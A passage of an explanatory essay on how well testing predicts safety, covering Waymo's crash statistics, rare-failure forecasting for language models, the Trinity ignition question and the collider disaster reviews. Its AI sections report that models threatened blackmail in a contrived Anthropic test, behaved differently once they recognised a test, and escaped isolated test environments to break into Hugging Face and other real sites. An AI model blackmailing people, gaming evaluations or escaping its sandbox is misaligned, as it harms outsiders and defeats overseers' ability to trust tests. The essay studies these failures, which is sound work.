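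Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the software, are a weaker proxy. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that California collected them to monitor each company's testing, not to compare companies, which choose different routes and report in different ways. Disengagement data can still help a company plan its own tests. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software that improves over time to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, and found that the models could be useful for such planning if their accuracy was checked.

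**Prior evidence** can also replace some of the test miles. Before a car reaches the road, engineers already know facts about its design, such as whether it has a separate emergency brake that works when the main software fails. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The usual method requires an assessor to assign a probability to every possible accident rate, and the assessor can easily choose probabilities that make the car look good without meaning to.

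Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief that the evidence can support, and the method assumes the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits it. In a simple version, the assessor gives a probability *θ* that the true rate is no higher than *ε*, an engineering target stricter than the tolerated rate *r*. The most pessimistic reading is that the car only just meets the target if it meets it at all, and is otherwise just above the tolerated rate. After *n* clean miles, the probability that the car is acceptable is then at least

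*θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn)]*.

Let *r* be the human death rate and *ε* a tenth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the target needs about 76 million clean miles to become 95% sure that it is as safe as human drivers. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 300 million, which is more than the original formula required. (The two kinds of confidence are not quite the same thing, but the comparison gives a fair idea of the scale.)

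A strong prior therefore greatly reduces the amount of test driving needed, but a weak one doesn't reduce it at all. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, likewise find substantial advantages when the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. But somebody has to justify the 90%. That figure might be reasonable for a simple brake with a backup, but it probably isn't for software that has learned to drive from examples until a good deal of other evidence supports it.

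### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before anyone had driven the miles that Kalra and Paddock called for. The service has since driven most of those miles. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its safety page now reports a 95% reduction over 271.3 million miles to the end of June. That is 55 fewer crashes than expected for human drivers, or about three instead of 58.

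The gap is too large for luck to explain, even with only three crashes. A true average of up to about nine crashes over the same distance could plausibly produce a count of three, so the advantage would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high.

These are the company's own figures, although anyone can download the data behind them and independent reviewers have examined the method for scientific journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to TechSpot, Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06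 for human drivers.

The two results are closer than they look. IIHS includes many crashes in which nobody was hurt, and Waymo's advantage is smallest in those. For crashes with an injury, IIHS finds a reduction of 81% and Waymo finds 82%. The results vary more between cities than between the two studies. IIHS puts the reduction in all police-reportable crashes at 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did 4% worse than people, though the sample was small.

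None of this helped anyone decide in 2020. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence, to decide whether a version of its software is ready, and later uses the crash record to check whether its decisions were sound.

### The death rate is still open

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's example. If nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, the company could now claim with just under 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than the average American driver.

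However, somebody has died. Humanoid Liability, a website for attorneys, dates the first fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo to January 2025 in San Francisco. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It includes them among crashes with serious injury or worse, and since there are only about three of those, its data can contain no more than three fatal ones. For *k* deaths, the confidence that the true rate is below *r* becomes

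*C = 1 − e^(−rn) × [1 + rn + (rn)²/2! + … + (rn)^k/k!]*.

At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *rn* is 2.96, which gives the following results.

| Deaths so far | Confidence that Waymo is below the human rate | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 95% | 275 million |
| 1 | 79% | 435 million |
| 2 | 57% | 578 million |
| 3 | 34% | 711 million |

Waymo therefore hasn't driven enough miles to settle the question, and it agrees that it has too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. At its present 4 million miles a week, it would reach 435 million in about April 2027, which is the target if there has been only one death by then. Each additional death adds at least 130 million miles to the target. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported in November that a crash involving two of the company's cars had left one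 person with life-threatening injuries.

The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison. It includes rural highways, where Waymo hardly drives, and it changes over time and was 1.73 in 1994. It counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo's method counts every car involved in a crash. Fatal crashes often involve two human-driven cars, so a rate per car would be higher and would make Waymo look better. On the other hand, the calculation treats every version of the software since 2020 as one driver. Waymo defends this as normal practice in road safety research and says dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. That is true, but it means nobody has a death rate for the version on the road today.

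Waymo's cars probably kill less often than human drivers, but the evidence for this comes from their record of serious injuries rather than deaths. They have 95% fewer serious crashes, so they could be deadlier than human drivers only if those crashes were unusually lethal, which would be surprising.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics mostly accept Waymo's crash count but dispute what the company compares it with. After analyzing the data that Waymo sends to the government, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026 to question how the company presents itself, The Verge Today reports.

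One complaint is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal data involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

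Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%. This is a good reply. Based on Jang's numbers, Waymo's injury crashes might have been about 50% more common if all the cars had carried passengers. Its 82% reduction would then shrink to roughly 72%, which would still be large.

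A related complaint is about the mix of crashes. Jang finds that driverless cars have proportionally fewer crashes in which a single vehicle hits something, and fewer in which one car turns across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own figures fit this pattern, with injury crashes down by 96% at intersections but rear-end injury crashes down by only 48%.

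This might simply show that other drivers are careless. It might also mean that robotaxis brake or stop unexpectedly, although Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving when they were hit. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use and stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched. This treats both kinds of car alike, but it omits a type of harm that stalled robotaxis may cause more often than human drivers do.

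Waymo's safety record also covers only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo tries to make the comparison with human drivers fair by excluding freeways from the human benchmark and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, and the cities in its data get hardly any snow. So the record is good evidence about streets like those in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but much weaker evidence about snowy streets, such as Denver's in January.

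Critics ask whether the average driver is the right standard, since that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional ride-hail drivers instead. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times as high as theirs, according to Gothamist.

It is reasonable to ask for a professional standard, but this result is weak evidence. Changing Lanes points out that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If that means the case rests on about three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author of the report, told Gothamist that Waymo's claims are thin because its cars "just haven't driven enough". That objection applies at least as strongly to her own finding. The report also compares crashes from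 several cities with those of New York drivers, although crash rates differ greatly from place to place.

Outsiders can't have this argument about other companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, a rival that later lost its California permits, but could not say whether that was many or few. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common measure to inconsistent reporting. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

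### Home and humanoid robots

Home and humanoid robots don't seem to have a comparable public record. The federal crash reports cover road vehicles, and no robot maker is known to publish hours of use alongside injuries, as Waymo does with miles. Both numbers are needed to calculate an injury rate. There is also no obvious benchmark for that rate. Police and insurers have counted car crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a similar count of injuries per hour when a relative or paid carer lifts someone out of bed.

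Safety standards could fill part of the gap, because they let a maker rely on good design as well as testing. For example, engineers can confirm in an afternoon that a robot's motors are too weak to break a bone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, since 2014. In 2025 it was still drafting another, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively to stay upright. Legged robots need their own rules because the usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power, and a two-legged robot without power may fall on someone nearby.

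Driverless cars have more standards, but they are incomplete. Liu and colleagues argue that these standards focus on malfunctions and fixed scenarios, so meeting them doesn't show how well a car that uses machine learning to drive copes with other traffic. Rules for comparing crash records are also unfinished. Researchers have agreed on a checklist, called RAVE, for studies that make these comparisons, and Waymo says work is under way to make it an international standard.

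## Why a passed test may not predict how an AI model behaves in use

A frontier AI model's test results can mislead people about how it will behave in use, even when the testers did everything properly. Waymo's cars do much the same job in San Diego as in Phoenix, so their record in one city is useful evidence about the other, but a frontier model has no such fixed job. Its developer may run thousands of tests before release, but users then send it far more queries than any test contains and give it work that no tester thought of. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

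### Ten thousand tests and a hundred million queries

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in every ten million queries. In a test of 10,000 queries, the chance of seeing this even once is about 0.1%. If users send 100 million queries a day, the chatbot will give dangerous instructions about ten times a day. If all 10,000 test answers are safe, the formula for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. A rate just below that limit would still mean about 30,000 failures a day at this volume.

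A language model also chooses its answers partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful question one time and answer it the next. Most safety tests ask each question only once or a few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. They collected one answer to each question with the randomness switched off and 10,000 with it on. A separate program judged which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer.

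| Model | One answer per question | 10,000 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many answers, a judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a figure of about 63%. But then Olmo would have scored at least that high too, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the higher figures. The percentages don't apply to the much larger models most people use, but the reason for the jump does, since any model whose answers vary at random can pass a question once and fail it later.

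### Forecasting from near misses

A model that answers a test query safely may still have had some chance of giving a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that chance to forecast failures that no test has produced. It measures the probability *p* of a dangerous answer to each test query, then examines how the highest *p* grows as the number of queries increases.

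Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting the dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. The developer would have good reason to expect trouble at that volume, even though the 1,000 test queries probably produced no dangerous answer.

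In the full method, Jones and colleagues turn each probability into a score,

*ψ = −ln(−ln p)*.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores will then lie close to a straight line. If *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, the line is

*ln S = aψ + b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest test scores and extend the line. The worst of *n* queries should score about *−(ln n + b)/a*, which they convert back into a probability.

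They tried this mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries asking for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could forecast from a small sample and check the forecast against the rest. Their forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

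The average error, though, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

Jones and colleagues also simulated deployments only up to a thousand times larger than the test, well short of real volumes. A developer who tests 10,000 queries and wants to predict behavior over a single day's 100 million must extrapolate by a factor of 10,000. The study's test and deployment queries also came from the same source.

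Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the method a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts labeled toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from two families. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

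Their explanation is that the line describes only the kinds of query in the test. If one prompt in 500 uses a trick that works far better than the rest, a test of 50 prompts will probably miss it, and the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary attempts. The line through those scores may fit perfectly, but it doesn't describe the trick. The forecast can also be too high or too low if the highest scores follow a curve instead of a line.

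Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line, which makes the forecast more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. The method is promising, but they have tried it only on models far smaller than frontier ones. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't count it. They checked for that and didn't find it.

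### Making a rare failure common enough to count

A developer who already knows which failure to look for can estimate its rate more directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the same correction that the Michigan team applied to its simulated traffic. They alter the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more likely, count those answers, and correct for the alteration. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly testing the unaltered model. With 500 samples, they can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

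Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe a model they had safety-trained to compare secret codes without leaking information about them. In 2,000 attempts the model typically made no mistakes, and neither did the version from before the training. Seeing no mistakes didn't establish how often either version would fail, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped.

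One method compares a model before and after training to work out how the training shifted the probability of each word. It then shifts the probabilities in the opposite direction, past their values before training, until mistakes are common. It measures the mistake rate there and uses it to estimate the rate in the trained model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 graded attempts, the method can estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to measure directly.

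That is a considerable saving, and a company's safety report would be more informative if it gave such an estimate instead of a zero. But the tester needs detailed access to both versions of the model. The tester also has to define the failure in advance, so the methods can't find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as early-stage.

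### New users, new tools and other agents

A developer can use a formula to account for the volume of use, but a change of setting is harder to account for because it can alter the rate of failure itself. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So new tools or users from a different profession might have a similar effect.

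*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains why a model's behavior in use is hard to test in advance. Developers mostly test a model alone, but companies use it in a larger system of data sources, other programs and people who act on its output. A failure may come from the connections between these parts. Users also change their queries after seeing what the model does, so the test queries go out of date.

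Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings in which he and his colleagues test a model. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, said that uncertainty grows as testers move from a model to a system and then to several agents working together.

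An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying something forbidden. A tester who watches a hundred of them separately will probably see nothing wrong. If 1,200 agents then work together on the same problem, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them tries it. If that agent can send messages to the others, they may copy it, and the rate for a single agent is no longer enough to estimate the harm.

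A passed test is even less likely to predict a model's behavior in use when evaluators have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Engineers have proposed using language models to control robots, which changes the setting more fundamentally because the model's words become movements. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models and found that they accepted dangerous and unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. Agreeing to this in a chat window hurts nobody directly, but a home robot that acted on it could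 leave someone stranded on the floor without a wheelchair.

Hundt and colleagues tested only the models' responses, so their results don't show how often a robot in a real home would do such a thing. Newer models may well refuse. But their work shows why a chatbot's safety record is weak evidence about a robot that runs on the same model. The harms are different, and a test for offensive language wouldn't include questions about wheelchairs.

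Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some models threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and closed off the alternatives until they got it. The test shows what a model can do in a contrived situation, but not how often models would do it in ordinary offices.

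### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has measured how well test results predict a model's behavior after release, using a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement, which is not sent to anyone. OpenAI then counts how many of the new replies contain each kind of misbehavior and uses the count to forecast how often that misbehavior will occur once the model is released.

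OpenAI tried this method on four GPT-5 series models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For one of the four, GPT-5.4, it finalized its forecasts before it could see any data from real use. This matters because researchers who already know the results can easily adjust a method to match them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares two ways of forecasting whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common from one model to the next. For kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the more traditional kind of test, were right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

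This is some of the best evidence that ordinary safety tests predict behavior in use poorly and that better tests are possible, but it comes from the company that makes the models and covers few categories. In 8 of the 11 categories in one comparison, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast that reused the previous model's rate.

The method can also miss failures. Old conversations contain only the requests people made to older models, and a stronger model will attract new ones. Even 1.3 million conversations would have only about a 12% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* says the company has extended the method to agents with tools, where replaying is harder because the tools have to respond as well.

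Independent researchers can't easily repeat tests that use real conversations because, as OpenAI acknowledges, those conversations are private and developers usually can't share them. The best evidence about a model is therefore often available only to the company that wants to sell it.

### When a model recognizes the test

Test questions are often recognizable as tests because they have invented company names, overly neat dilemmas, and conveniently timed temptations to misbehave. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, it will behave worse in use than it did on the test.

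Researchers usually measure whether a model is aware of being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, described an experimental training run in which the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source whose numbers need checking against the original reports, gives a rate of 58% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for its earlier Opus 4.1. It also says Apollo Research could not properly assess a later model, Opus 4.6, because it was too aware of being tested. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

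OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some tests of their behavior. Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, wrote of AI models in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they think nobody is watching.

A little algebra shows how much awareness weakens a test. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model recognizes and *t* the rate of misbehavior in the tests as a whole. Make the pessimistic assumption that the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. Its rate when it doesn't is then

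*t/(1 − a)*.

If *a*, the share of tests the model recognizes, is 20.6%, the true rate of misbehavior is about 1.3 times the measured rate. At 58% it is 2.4 times, and at 95% it is 20 times. If the tests found no misbehavior, the tester should count only the share that the model didn't recognize, so 10,000 clean tests count as only 4,200 when *a* is 58%. If the model recognizes every test, none of them count, however many are run.

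The formula assumes that recognition is spread evenly across tests, so it may understate the risk from moderate awareness. A model might treat a recipe request as ordinary use and recognize a test only when it is placed in an elaborate scenario where it could sabotage its developer. An average recognition rate of 20% would then greatly understate how often the model recognizes the tests that matter most. A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it, so the measured rate is probably too low.

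More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models in OpenAI's simulation showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as they did in real use. This approach works for misbehavior that ordinary conversations can bring out. But few old conversations give a model the chance to copy its own weights, so a tester who wants to study that has to invent a scenario.

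Test results are still useful. Mallen told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve some very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another nonprofit that tests models, said that evaluations remain among the industry's best evidence about safety. A model's awareness that it is being tested mostly weakens the evidence from a passed test. A failed test keeps much of its value, because a model that misbehaves when it recognizes a test may well misbehave at other times.

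### Tests that reached outsiders

One way to make a test more realistic is to give the model real tools and a realistic computer network. In 2026, several such tests affected people who were not involved in them.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, which also touched four accounts on four other services. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

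Even afterwards, the investigators struggled to work out what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. He said that people lack good ways to understand what a group of agents is doing. If experts with the full records can't easily reconstruct such an event, testers are unlikely to predict the next one from runs with a single agent.

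The three break-ins that Anthropic found among its 141,000 test runs were a different kind of failure. Two of the victims Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins until it told them. In one case, the model published harmful software that outside computers downloaded and ran.

OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test by an outside firm, Irregular. The testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did. The invented name of its target happened to match a real website, which the model broke into. According to SC Media, the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. This is the reverse of evaluation awareness, and it is dangerous for the same reason, because the model's behavior depended on a false belief about its surroundings. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario.

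The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%), compared with one case per 47,000 in Anthropic's review. The figures aren't comparable, because an unsanctioned action need not involve breaking into anything, and because one faulty scenario can fail repeatedly while thousands of sound ones never do. A tester running the faulty scenario would therefore face a higher risk than Anthropic's average suggests.

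Testing a model just before release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that outside evaluators have usually examined the finished model shortly before release. The Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has an interest in recommending this because it hopes to do the work, but its point about timing is correct.

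In November OpenAI named Apollo, METR and two other groups as outside assessors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold some information from Apollo and choose which staff its assessors can speak to. That gives them much less access than an employee would have.

### Exposure decides whether a test is a deployment

In the incidents of 2026, testing and deployment were not the separate stages implied by Altman's claim that a company can learn about some risks only by shipping its product. A system is deployed when outsiders are exposed to it, so the July evaluation became a deployment when the agents reached Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to deploy anything.

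By contrast, OpenAI's simulation uses more than a million real conversations to capture how people talk to a model, without giving any user an answer from the untested version. Developers can therefore learn much of what seems to require a release from past use, at little risk to anyone. The people in those conversations have an interest in their privacy, but a privacy breach is less serious than a break-in, and OpenAI says it has taken steps to prevent such a breach.

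A regulator should ask who could get hurt if the model does the worst thing it can, and whether anything would stop it. It should put little weight on whether the company calls something a test. Replaying a conversation could hurt almost nobody, but a thousand agents with hacking skills and a possible route to the internet could hurt any organization with a computer online. A trial like that needs containment, a way to stop it and approval from somebody outside the company, all of which van de Poel requires of a public experiment. Waymo needed public approval to expand, but nobody asked for Hugging Face's approval.

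Some effects will still appear only in use, such as a profession's gradual loss of skill, which no replay can show. Altman is right about effects like this one, but they tend to build up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. A break-in, by contrast, can be over in a weekend, and the methods for forecasting one are still unreliable.

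## Judging a disaster that cannot be tried out even once

Testers learn how often a machine causes harm by counting its failures, and a company that releases it in stages limits how many people each failure hurts. Neither method helps when the first failure would kill everyone. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine would destroy the world less than once in a million years would take three million years of operation without such a failure, so any earlier answer has to come from theory.

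Physicists have tried to judge the risk of such a disaster at least twice, for the first atomic bomb and later for two large particle colliders. They used some of the best-tested theories in science. None of the feared disasters happened, but some of their reasoning contained mistakes.

### Could the first atomic bomb set fire to the air?

Light atomic nuclei, including those of nitrogen, can fuse and release energy when they get hot enough. Air is mostly nitrogen. In the 1940s, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air around it so much that the nitrogen fused, heated the next layer of air, and spread the reaction around the world.

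Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out an answer in a Los Alamos report known as LA-602. They compared two rates:

1. Fusion heats the nuclei in a region of air, and the nuclei pass some of that energy to electrons.
2. The electrons give off radiation as they fly past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.
3. The reaction can spread only if each new region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to radiation.

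Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger, such as that nuclei fuse whenever they collide. The energy losses still exceeded the energy gains at every temperature.

At about 100 billion degrees the margin was small, with losses only around 1.6 times the gains. But heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature, one more than a hundred meters across, would have required fissioning over a thousand tons of bomb fuel, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms. In a ball that large, the escaping radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons, which would increase the losses.

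The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way they hadn't analyzed, and said the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. Konopinski and Teller had written an earlier report in 1943, but it is unclear how closely its reasoning matched that of LA-602. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicists already knew by the time of Trinity that the atmosphere couldn't ignite, and Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would wipe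 out life on Earth.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number from this episode comes from Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime project's laboratory in Chicago, and appears in none of these calculations. He discussed the danger with the novelist Pearl Buck for a magazine article in 1959. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives three in a million as his threshold. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead reports that he calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that figure.

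Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure, since LA-602 contains no probability of disaster and no results from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought there was no plausible way to reach the conditions for ignition, so it made no sense to give a probability.

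Kent suspects that Compton did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck. If he did, it shows how much risk he was prepared to accept. About 2.4 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

Bethe seems to have been right about the physics. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb as powerful as 20 trillion tons of TNT. But a proof that something is impossible may still contain a mistake, so there was always some probability to discuss, even if nobody could calculate it.

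### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them and mentioned another possibility, the strangelet, which he called "not plausible". This only raised more questions, and the laboratory commissioned a safety review, which Wilczek wrote with three others.

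Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three disasters:

- **A black hole** might form and swallow the Earth.
- **Vacuum decay** might begin. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent collision could tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- **A strangelet** might form. This is a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks, particles that ordinary matter lacks. If it were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei and convert them, until the whole Earth was strange matter.

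The reviewers had two kinds of argument, one of which was theoretical. A strangelet disaster requires that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough to cause harm, that these lumps be negatively charged, and that a collision be able to make them. The reviewers had reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

The other is the cosmic-ray argument. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, which amounts to a natural version of the experiment. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be strange matter by now. The reviewers estimated that iron nuclei had struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies similar to those of older colliders, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

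Natural collisions can provide a long test record for a machine that nobody has switched on, but only if they are similar enough to the artificial ones. Cosmic rays contain little gold. They also hit the Moon at high speed, so a strangelet from such a collision might break up before it stopped, while one made in a collider's head-on collision could be nearly still. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see few exploding stars. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined ways this argument could also fail. For instance, a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but still last long enough to destroy the Earth if a collider made it here.

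Jaffe and his colleagues accepted that both limits could fail under sufficiently unlikely assumptions, but replied that these assumptions, even if true, would not make it any more likely that RHIC could produce a dangerous strangelet. They relied mainly on the theoretical argument.

### Small probabilities and large numbers of deaths

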